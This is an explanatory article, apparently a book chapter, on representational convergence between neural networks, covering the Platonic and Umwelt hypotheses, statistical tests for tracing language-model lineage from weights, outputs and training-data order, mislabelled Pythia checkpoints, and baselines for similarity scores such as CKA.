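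Much of the older evidence bears only on whether networks need to share particular training examples. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. One network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures of objects, and the other on Places, a collection of scenes. The combined network still worked well, so the two had compatible representations despite their different training sets. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Both datasets, however, consist of photographs that people took and other people sorted into categories.

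### The Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that networks converge on the world itself. It proposes that networks with different objectives, data and data types are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who know the world outside only from the shadows it casts. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and training gradually recovers the world that cast them.

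"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those which performed well on more tasks were also more alike. It then compared vision models, which were given pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which were given the captions. For each picture and its caption, it measured how far the two networks agreed on the nearest neighbours, meaning the items with the most similar representations. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. Agreement was higher for CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, and it fell after they were trained further on image classification. Both results would be expected if shared training material accounts for some of the agreement.

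*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives three possible causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broadly trained networks have less room to differ. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and the paper proposes that this bias grows with size. All three could produce real convergence, but the bias towards simplicity comes from the networks and their training. Any agreement it caused would show what such networks tend to learn, whether or not the world is simple.

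The paper also contains a mathematical argument, which concerns networks that learn to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the dot product of two items' representations in such a network equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the chance that a and b occur close together. Suppose a dog is present 10% of the time, a leash 5% of the time, and both 2% of the time. If they were independent, they would occur together 0.5% of the time. They actually do so four times as often, so their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose also that every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Replacing images with sentences then leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so an image network and a text network would end up with the same dot products.

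In a real dataset, though, these probabilities are frequencies in the record. If photographers and writers both pay more attention to pets than to strays, dogs and leashes will appear together more often in both records than they do in the world, and both networks will learn the same exaggerated association. The mathematics therefore predicts agreement whether it comes from shared human selection or from a shared world. The argument avoids this problem only by assuming that observation neither loses nor distorts anything.

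Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real observations are not like this. No sentence conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed, as expected if missing information limits agreement. The overlap between neighbours reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which would mean that fewer than two of ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

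"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" notes that developers have habits in common. Many researchers want AI systems that reason and perform as people do, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs can also succeed because they suit the available chips, an effect Sara Hooker named the hardware lottery. Two laboratories that have never exchanged weights or data may therefore build similar networks for reasons that have little to do with the world the networks model.

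Some philosophical critics accept that networks are alike but reject the proposed explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues describe it, is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. This objection affects what the hypothesis means more than what it predicts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations, which can be tested by measuring the agreement against a baseline.

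A rival explanation uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term Umwelt, meaning the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that a network's data, architecture and objective give it an Umwelt too, and that networks are alike to the extent that these constraints overlap. Networks that learn under different constraints should differ in systematic ways. For instance, a network for recognising dog breeds and one for detecting tumours will represent different things without either being a failed version of the other.

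On this view, today's networks agree because they share a human-centred Umwelt (perceptual world). People took their training images, mostly of human surroundings, and named the categories they learn. Most networks in such studies are also convolutional networks or transformers (the design behind current language models). Bosch and colleagues propose widening the sample to include other architectures and objectives, and data such as smells, echolocation or the sensory worlds of other species.

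Much of the evidence doesn't decide between the Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses. Bees and humans see differently, but the Platonic hypothesis is about large, general systems with rich data, and its proponents expected specialised ones to differ. The Umwelt hypothesis can explain any similarity or difference by whether constraints overlap, so researchers can test it only if they specify the constraints in advance. A decisive experiment would be to train increasingly capable, general networks on datasets that share very little human selection. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the networks would become more alike as they improved, and the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that they would stay in separate groups. Until someone does this, the human-centred explanation is safer for most existing results, because it assumes less about networks that nobody has built.

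### A worked list for two models

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, compared Microsoft's Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They masked ten words or phrases in a prompt in every combination, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. From each model's outputs, they calculated the effects of single words and the joint effects of combinations. "Not" and "good", for example, may have an effect as a pair that neither has separately. The two models shared a high proportion of these effects, especially those of single words and pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe this as convergence between heterogeneous networks.

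Most of the list for this pair comes from the developers' own reports: the *Phi-4 Technical Report* by Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Qwen report is relevant because DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

| Route | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights or base model | Microsoft's own pretraining | Qwen2.5-14B | None disclosed |
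| Initialization scheme | Undisclosed | Undisclosed for Qwen2.5 | Unknown |
| Training data | About 10 trillion tokens, with sources including Common Crawl, Wikipedia, PubMed Central and GitHub | 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, with no full list of sources, then about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek | Very probably web pages and GitHub code; amount undisclosed |
| Teacher or model-written text | GPT-4o; also GPT-4 Turbo in preference training | Qwen2 models for Qwen2.5, then DeepSeek's larger models | No direct teacher disclosed; OpenAI models possible indirectly |
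| Architecture and tokenizer | Decoder-only transformer; vocabulary of 100,352 | Decoder-only transformer with 48 layers; 151,643 regular tokens | General design; probably part of the vocabulary |

The models can fairly be called "heterogeneous" in their weights. Neither developer mentions using the other's weights, so the learned effects probably arose in separate training runs. The lack of information about initialization schemes matters little, because a shared scheme would carry no learned content.

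The overlap in data is harder to assess. Qwen2.5 reused code data from its sister model, Qwen2.5-Coder. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) traces that data to public repositories such as GitHub and to web crawls. Microsoft also names GitHub as a source, but neither company has published its dataset, so outsiders cannot count the documents the two datasets share.

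Phi-4's training consisted of 15% filtered web text, 15% rewritten web text, 40% other synthetic text, 20% code and 10% acquired sources such as books and academic papers. Microsoft used the filtered web text about 1.2 times on average but the synthetic text 13.8 times. A web page that also appeared in another network's training data may therefore have influenced Phi-4 less than a page of synthetic text did.

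Developers also used models to select human-written text. Microsoft filtered web pages with small classifiers trained on about a million language-model judgements, and the Qwen team used Qwen2 models to score and balance its data. A teacher model can therefore influence a student model without writing any of its training text.

The indirect connection through OpenAI is easy to miss. Abdin and colleagues describe GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base and reports that it put no synthetic data into that model's pretraining. But it found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI models, and it acknowledged that the base model may have learned from them. An answering style could therefore have passed from OpenAI's models through web pages to DeepSeek-V3-Base, then to R1 and the distilled model.

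This route is probably weak for single-word effects. DeepSeek's samples average about 5,355 tokens and total roughly 4.3 billion, about one four-thousandth of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour out of proportion to the amount of data used, but the distilled model most likely learned the meanings of ordinary words from Qwen's data. Phi-4 also didn't get everything from its teacher, GPT-4o, since it scores 56.1 to GPT-4o's 50.6 on a test of graduate-level science questions and 80.4 to 74.6 on competition mathematics.

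The two tokenizers differ in size but may share an origin. Jinze Bai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the original Qwen tokenizer, which Qwen2.5 still uses, started from OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary and added Chinese and other entries. Microsoft says that Phi-4 uses OpenAI's tiktoken tokenizer, and the size of its vocabulary is consistent with a padded copy of cl100k_base. If Phi-4 does use that vocabulary, the two models split many English words the same way because their developers copied the same file. This could make word-level effects easier to match, although Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by masking whole words and phrases.

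The shared effects are therefore reasonable evidence that separately trained transformers come to use words in similar ways when they learn from much the same human text. They are weak evidence for the set of universal optimal interactions that Zhang and colleagues ask about, because establishing one would require agreement between models with much less in common. An easy next step would be to compare Phi-4 with the original Qwen2.5-14B. If the likeness is just as strong, the indirect connection through DeepSeek's samples did not produce it. OpenAI-written pages in Qwen's own web data would remain a possible cause.

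## Check the pedigree from weights, outputs and records

The comparison of Phi-4 with DeepSeek's model relied on the assumption that neither company had used the other's weights, because neither mentioned doing so. Developers can leave a parent model out of their reports or name the wrong one, and a third party who re-uploads a model may lose the record of its origins. But training leaves traces in a model's weights and outputs, which outsiders can use to check the documented history.

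### Swapping two hidden units

One of these traces is the order in which a network's units happen to be stored. Take a small network with one input x and two hidden units, which are units between the input and the output:

y = a₁ · f(w₁x) + a₂ · f(w₂x)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights leading into the hidden units, a₁ and a₂ are the weights leading out of them, and f is a fixed function. Suppose unit 1 has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 5, and unit 2 has −2 and 4. If we swap the units along with their weights, the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order. Every weight in the file has moved, but y is the same for every input. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's behaviour, and a layer in a large language model has thousands of units.

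The order of units in a hidden layer comes from the random initialization. Nothing in the task or the data favours one order over another, so two separately initialized networks are unlikely to have the same order, whereas a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's. A matching order, like shared mistakes in manuscripts, is therefore hard to explain without descent.

### The independence test, step by step

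Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they are if the models started from separate, randomly drawn initial weights.

The test requires an estimate of how alike two independent models would look, but retraining one of them many times to get it would take far too much computation. A researcher can instead shuffle the hidden units within a layer of the finished model, which gives a copy that training was just as likely to have produced. This works because of permutation symmetry: standard initialization schemes and training algorithms treat all the hidden units in a layer alike. Every starting order of the units was therefore equally likely, and a different starting order would have led to the same trained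 network with its units in that order.

In the simplest version, the researcher measures the distance between the two models' weights, then shuffles the first model's units 99 times and measures the distance again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to give the smallest distance. If the original order gives a smaller distance than all 99 shuffled copies, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent) is 1/100, or 0.01. Zhu and colleagues found that the distance between weights works well once each pair is compared with its own shuffled copies. Earlier researchers had dismissed this distance as unreliable because some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones.

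However, 99 copies can never give a p-value below 0.01. A faster version replaces the copies with a formula:

1. Take the weights leading into each hidden unit of one layer, in both models.
2. Compute how similar each unit in the first model is to each unit in the second.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the resulting order and the original order. It is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position, and close to 0 on average if the pairing is random.
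5. Convert the correlation into a p-value.

Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 of the first model pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the second. The differences in position are 0, 0, 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 2. With n units, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

The next formula turns this into a t statistic, which has a known distribution:

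t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²)) = 0.9 × √(3 ÷ 0.19) ≈ 3.58

With n − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom, a value this high has a probability of about 0.02. The formula is a poor approximation for five units. Of the 120 possible orders, five have a correlation of 0.9 or more (the original order and the four that swap two neighbours), so the exact probability is 5/120, or about 0.04. The approximation is much better in layers with thousands of units.

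The test then combines the p-values from all the layers. This is valid because shuffling each layer's units separately doesn't change what the network does, so for independent models the pairing in one layer carries no information about the pairing in another. Two layers that each gave p = 0.02 would have a combined p-value of about 0.0035, and Llama-7B has 32 such layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related, and the tests detected all 69. The table compares some of the models with Llama 2:

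| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Difference in outputs (log scale; lower means more alike) | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (first version) | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma, a model for mathematics, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2, over a third as many as Llama 2 received, but the order of its units still showed that it descended from Llama 2. Comparing outputs would have been misleading, because Llama 2's outputs are closer to those of the first Llama, which is unrelated, than to those of any of the three descendants. The weight test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

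### What the test counts as independent

The test treats only the starting weights as random. If two models' starting weights were drawn separately, the models count as independent, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Zhu and colleagues checked the same-data case by training two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values from the weights were between 0.64 and 0.82, so the test correctly gave no sign of a relationship.

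A high p-value is evidence against common starting weights or a common base model, but it does not rule out the other four routes to agreement. Someone who finds the same feature in two models that pass this test can say it arose in two training runs, but both models may still have learned it from the same data or the same teacher.

A low p-value also doesn't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings, and it doesn't show that a particular trait was inherited, since fine-tuning may have produced the trait separately in each model.

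The fast test is also easy to evade. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can shuffle its hidden units afterwards, which destroys the evidence without affecting the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for layers in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up projection. A shuffle that preserves the layer's behaviour has to move both sets together. The test matches units between the two models by their gate activity, matches them again by their up-projection activity, and checks whether the two matchings agree. In related models they should agree however the units have been shuffled. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs of models its output was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a real p-value would be.

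It also works on models of different sizes, so it can trace separate parts of a model. Meta had reported that it made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, removing some of its layers and units. Comparing all 32 layers of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller one takes 896 tests. At the cut-off of 0.0001 that Zhu and colleagues used, chance alone would produce a false match in fewer than one in ten such sets of tests. They could identify which layer of Llama 3.1 each layer of Llama 3.2 had probably come from. Within the first layer, the 8,192 surviving units were spread across all 14,336 of the originals. Parts of the same model can also have different origins. StripedHyena-7B, for example, appears to share its embedding layer and some of its attention weights with Mistral-7B, but not the rest.

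The second test can evidently respond to close imitation of a layer as well as to copied weights. To simulate a determined attempt to hide a model's origin, Zhu and colleagues replaced layers of Vicuna 1.5 one at a time with new layers twice as wide, which started from random weights and learned to reproduce the old layers' outputs. The test still detected the relationship to Llama 2 in every replaced layer, even though those layers contained no copied weights. This helps with tracing intellectual property but complicates counting origins, because a match in one layer could come from distillation of that layer. Ordinary distillation, however, copies only a model's final outputs and doesn't force the layers to correspond.

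### The order of the training data

The order in which a model saw its training data leaves a second arbitrary trace. Language models tend to remember recent examples better than early ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this tendency to test whether one model derives from another in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which faint traces of earlier writing remain under the new text.

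Suppose Alice trained a model on shuffled data and suspects that Bob's model derives from it. She measures the probability that Bob's model assigns to each of a sample of her training examples, then computes the rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in her training run. If Bob's model derives from hers, later examples should tend to be more probable. Otherwise, there should be no correlation, since a model that doesn't derive from hers couldn't reflect a random order that only her run used.

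Training order is useful for distinguishing descent from shared data. If Bob trains on every document Alice used but shuffles them himself, his model will not reflect her order. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this with two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models trained on nearly the same data in different orders. One model's training order correlated with its own probabilities but not with the other model's.

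The correlations are tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With n examples, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√n. A true correlation of 0.01 would therefore be hard to detect with 10,000 examples, because chance correlations would be just as large. With a million examples, it would be ten times the chance level, and the p-value would be about 10⁻²³. Some texts are also easier than others for any model to predict. Subtracting the log-probabilities from an unrelated reference model removes much of this variation, and reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold.

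Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo base models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The clearest failures were three small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test requires Alice's training data in its original order, and either the token probabilities of Bob's model or enough of its answers to estimate them. It does not require Bob's weights. The training data is harder to get, because few developers publish even a list of what they used. Outsiders therefore cannot run the test on Phi-4 and Qwen2.5, although Microsoft and Alibaba could run it internally.

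The test also has versions for when Alice has only text from Bob. One counts phrases that the text shares with each part of her training data, and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last stretch of her model's training on reshuffled data and checks whether Bob's text is more probable under the original model. With OLMo 2 models, 640 tokens gave median p-values of about 0.006 and 0.001, depending on the model's size. Since a model's text carries traces of its data order, a student model trained on that text might carry them too. But the derived models in the main experiments were fine-tunes or averages of fine-tunes, so it is unclear how well the test detects distillation.

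### Weight spectra and fine-tuning paths

Two methods from 2026 aim to show how models are related, as well as whether they are. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, sorted pairs of models into three groups: independent origins, the same series (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), and a common base model. Their method starts from the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Squaring and adding these values gives the matrix's spectral energy. For each model, the method lists the square root of the energy for every layer. It stretches the shorter list if the models differ in depth, then correlates the two lists.

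Across more than 110 pairs, the scores of the three groups were largely separate. Pairs with a common base scored close to 1. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 share a developer and some design choices but differ in architecture and pretraining data. Comparisons between them averaged 0.479, which is between the averages for independent pairs and same-series pairs. A second measure, which compares the directions in which the matrices stretch their inputs, can distinguish closely related models. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on more of one dataset, while the energy score barely changed.

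This method requires both models' weights, and it lacks the independence test's guarantee about false positives. Chen and colleagues set the boundaries between groups using the average scores of pairs whose relationships they already knew. More importantly, two models can score highly even if neither's weights were copied from the other. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 score highly because the same team made them with the same recipe, and another team that used a similar recipe might get a similar profile. If separately trained networks also end up in a common weight subspace, as Prakhar Kaushik and colleagues claimed in 2025, general similarity between weights is even weaker evidence of descent. The spectral score is most useful for flagging a possible shared recipe, which the independence test is designed not to detect.

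Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to recover which models descend from which without access to weights. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's training examples, and its descendants inherit much of the increase. A model should therefore differ from its parent on only one task.

Invented numbers show how this gives a direction. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The average log-probabilities per token are:

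| Model | Mathematics examples | Translation examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Maths model | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| Translation model | −1.3 | −1.7 |

To score a candidate parent, the method takes the child's largest gain over it and subtracts the second-largest gain or the size of the largest loss, whichever is greater. The changes from the maths model to the translation model are −0.1 and +0.8, so the maths model scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 as the parent. The changes from the base model to the translation model are +0.7 and +0.8, so the base model scores only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, because the translation model has large gains over it on two tasks. Treating the translation model as the parent of the maths model gives 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

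This version is called TRACE-Edge. A variant, TRACE-Set, first works out which tasks lie in each model's past and then looks for a parent whose history is one task shorter. Ogawa and colleagues tested both on 25 small trees that they had made themselves, and measured the share of models for which each method named the correct parent:

| Method | With the fine-tuning examples | With new examples of the same kind |
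|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Tree based on disagreement between outputs | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Random choice of parent | About 0.16 | About 0.16 |

The methods do well when the investigator has the fine-tuning examples, but lose much of their advantage without them. They also assume that the investigator knows the base model and every task used, that no model is missing from the set, and that nobody merged two models. Collections on public sites often break several of these assumptions. The methods are mainly of interest for closed models, because when the weights were available, a tree based only on the distances between them recovered every parent-child link in the test, though not which model was the parent.

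### Trees built from outputs

Other researchers have borrowed the biologists' tree-building methods outright and applied them to the text that models produce. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treated each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as an allele, or variant, of that gene. They gave every model the same 128 prompts, sampled 32 short continuations for each, and computed a similarity that geneticists use to compare populations:

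S = Σ P₁(a)P₂(a) ÷ √(Σ P₁(a)² × Σ P₂(a)²)

P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the frequencies with which the two models give continuation a, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. For example, if there were one prompt, and the first model continued it with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20%, and the second 60% and 40%, S would be 0.56 ÷ √(0.68 × 0.52), or about 0.94. The distance is −log S, here about 0.06. The standard neighbour joining algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

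Yax and colleagues applied this to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The trees mostly grouped models into their known families, and the branching for five models derived from Mistral-7B exactly matched their documented history. The method needs only about 4,000 short queries per model and no other access. But the trees mixed together the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, none of which descends from another. Yax and colleagues pointed out that all three had trained on similar data from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

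*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 305 models. Each model answers 600 questions from six standard benchmarks. A separate program converts the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and a random projection compresses these into one short vector, the model's "DNA". A tree built from these vectors matches some known history, such as the field's move from encoder-decoder to decoder-only models, and suggests relationships that nobody had documented.

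The name is misleading, though. Wu and colleagues define a model's DNA so that the distance between two models' DNA stays within fixed multiples of the distance between their behaviour:

c₁ × (distance in behaviour) ≤ (distance in DNA) ≤ c₂ × (distance in behaviour)

By this definition, two models that behave alike must have similar DNA, whatever their history. Biological DNA is useful for detecting convergence because organisms can share a trait without having similar DNA overall. Bats and birds both fly, but most of their DNA has nothing to do with flight, and it places bats among the mammals.

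Using trees of this kind to separate convergence from descent is therefore circular. If two unrelated models converged on the same behaviour, the method would place them close together, and a researcher who trusted the tree would conclude that they had inherited it. A biologist who built a tree from wings alone would make the same mistake, but could correct it by comparing hair, milk and ear bones. Varying the prompts helps a little, but it doesn't provide comparably independent evidence, because all of a model's answers come from one network and one body of data. The comparison with Llama 2 showed that an unrelated model's outputs can be closer to the original's than a descendant's are, and Kuditipudi and colleagues found the same with models trained on similar data.

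Like Patterson's test of similarity, trees built from model outputs are still an easy way to find candidates, especially among closed models. To confirm descent, a researcher needs a trace that shared behaviour or data would not produce, such as the order of hidden units or of training examples.

### What the records cover

For most models, documentation is the quickest source of a pedigree and the first place to look. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lets developers name a base model on a model's page. They can also say whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of added weights), a quantized copy (one with weights stored at lower precision) or a merge of several models. A reader can follow these links back to the original base model if every developer along the way filled them in. However, Ogawa and colleagues point out that developers supply this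 information voluntarily and the site has no way to verify it.

Even a complete set of links would show only which models inherited weights from which others. A teacher model, a random seed or an overlap in pretraining data may be mentioned on a model's page, in a technical report, or nowhere. The absence of a link between two models is therefore weak evidence that they are independent.

Even carefully documented research models can be mislabeled. The nonprofit EleutherAI created the Pythia models for studying how language models learn, and published their training data in order. Some versions were trained on a large text collection called the Pile, and others, labeled "deduped", on the Pile with duplicate documents removed. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied their data-order test to pythia-2.8b-deduped, they found that it had almost certainly been trained on the ordinary Pile, with a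 p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Anyone who used that model to study the effect of removing duplicates was therefore using a model whose training data still contained them.

A second error concerns starting weights and matters directly for claims of convergence. The PolyPythias are extra training runs of small Pythia models that let researchers change one source of randomness at a time. Three of the 160-million-parameter models, called "weight-seed" models, were supposed to have different starting weights from the original Pythia-160M but the same data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, wanted to use them to study whether traits can pass between models with different starting weights, and first checked the released files.

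In the files saved at step 0, before any training, each model's random weights appeared to have been drawn separately from Pythia-160M's. The distance between the two sets was about √2 times the length of either, as expected for separate draws, because long lists of random numbers are almost at right angles to each other. But at step 1 the weights were identical to Pythia-160M's, so something had reset them. To confirm that the finished models came from these reset weights, Tang and colleagues looked at rows of the embedding table that correspond to no real token. Training data never affects these rows, which only shrink over time, and in all three finished models they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1.

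The three weight-seed models are not exact copies of Pythia-160M, because the training algorithm kept a record of its first gradient, computed from the discarded weights. That small disturbance grew during training, and by the end the models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models that had started from the same weights and seen the data in another order. Someone who looked only at the finished weights could easily have taken this distance as confirmation that the starting weights differed.

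Pythia-160M and the three weight-seed models share the same starting weights, so a study that treated them as four separate starts would have had only one. Any feature common to all four could have depended on that single draw of weights, which is the explanation the models were meant to rule out. Tang and colleagues also found that the "data-seed" models, which were meant to vary only the data order, did not use the documented orders, although their orders did differ from Pythia-160M's. The "full-seed" models, which vary both, do have different starting weights as described. For their own comparisons, Tang and colleagues trained new models from scratch with different starting weights and the original data order.

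## Measure the likeness against a baseline

Two things with separate histories can be alike by chance, and some measurements make almost any two things look alike. Researchers therefore can't interpret a likeness score until they know what it would be if the process they are testing for had not occurred. Biologists argued over this kind of baseline in studies of echolocation.

Many bats and toothed whales, including dolphins, find their prey by calling and listening for echoes, an ability the two groups evolved separately. In 2013 Joe Parker and colleagues searched the genomes of bats and dolphins for proteins that had changed in the same way in both. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and a site in the chain counts as convergent if both lineages independently switched to the same amino acid there. This first genome-wide search found more than 100 places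 that might have contributed to echolocation, according to Dong, Wang and Qu (2024) in *WGCCRR*.

But lineages also undergo identical changes for reasons unrelated to hearing. Most sites tolerate only a few amino acids, so two lineages that both change at a site will sometimes end up with the same one. In 2015, Gregg Thomas and Matthew Hahn counted identical changes between many pairs of mammals, including pairs that do not share echolocation. The pairs that share it did have identical changes, but no more than expected from the other pairs. Zhengting Zou and Jianzhi Zhang reached the same conclusion that year.

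Zou's later work puts the comparison into a ratio. For each gene, Chen and Zou (2025), in *Detecting Convergence of Amino Acid Physicochemical Properties*, calculate

R = O ÷ E

where O is the number of convergent sites they observe and E is the number they would expect if natural selection had not favoured the changes. They estimate E from how readily each amino acid replaces each other one, how common each is in that gene, and how much each lineage has changed.

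When many genes are tested, some will have a high R by chance. Suppose a protein has 500 sites, each of two lineages has changed at 10% of them, and two changes at the same site have a one in ten chance of producing the same amino acid. Then E = 500 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. A researcher who finds three convergent sites gets R = 6, and the chance of finding three or more is only about 1.4%. But Chen and Zou started from 14,509 genes, and if all of them were like this one, about 200 would have at least three convergent sites by chance. Chen and Zou therefore use a high R only as a first filter, and then look for other evidence, such as whether the genes have relevant functions.

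They also use a control that depends less on getting E right. They replace the toothed whales with cattle and their close relatives, which are related to toothed whales but do not echolocate, and rerun the analysis. If bats and cattle show as much excess as bats and dolphins, echolocation is not the cause.

The claim about the whole genome failed, but claims about particular genes held up where there was evidence beyond the count of convergent changes. The best known concerns prestin, a protein that helps cells in the inner ear amplify sound. In both echolocating bats and toothed whales, the amino acid at position 7 changed from asparagine to threonine, and researchers have linked this change to better high-frequency hearing. Dong and colleagues report that experiments support a role for several convergent changes in prestin, and an indirect role for some in the genes of fast muscle fibres.

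### Two scores that can disagree

Most comparisons between networks use one of two scores. To compute either one, researchers first give both networks the same n inputs and record each network's representations at some layer.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the overall arrangement of the inputs. Let xᵢ be the first network's representation of input i, after subtracting its average over all the inputs, and let yᵢ be the same for the second network. The dot product xᵢ · xⱼ is large when the first network represents inputs i and j alike. Linear CKA, the usual version, measures how well the two networks' tables of dot products match:

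CKA = Σ (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ) ÷ √(Σ (xᵢ · xⱼ)² × Σ (yᵢ · yⱼ)²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler. For each input, list the k inputs that each network places closest to it, and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over all inputs of (neighbours on both lists ÷ k)

Suppose three tiny networks have one unit each, and respond to six pictures as follows:

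| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −11 | −1 | −11 |
| Dog | −9 | 1 | −6 |
| Car | −1 | −11 | −4 |
| Lorry | 1 | −9 | 4 |
| Rose | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Tulip | 11 | 11 | 11 |

With a single unit, CKA reduces to (Σxy)² ÷ (Σx² × Σy²). For A and B this is 206² ÷ (406 × 406), or about 0.26. In both networks, the cat and dog are nearest neighbours, as are the car and lorry, and the rose and tulip, so with k = 1 their overlap is 1. For A and C, CKA is 358² ÷ (406 × 346), or about 0.91, but only the cat and the tulip keep the same nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 1/3. C is therefore more like A by CKA, but B is more like A by nearest-neighbour overlap.

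Each score ignores something different. Rotating a representation, reordering its units or multiplying all its values by the same number does not change its CKA score. That is usually desirable, since the order of hidden units depends only on random initialization. But large distances dominate the score, so it can miss changes in which inputs are close together. Neighbour overlap uses distances only to decide which inputs are nearest, and it ignores how the groups of neighbours are arranged.

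### What chance alone would score

If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a k ÷ (n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the neighbour overlap expected by chance is also k ÷ (n − 1). In the six-picture example, this is 1/5. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, which gives a chance level of about 0.01. It reported an overlap of 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

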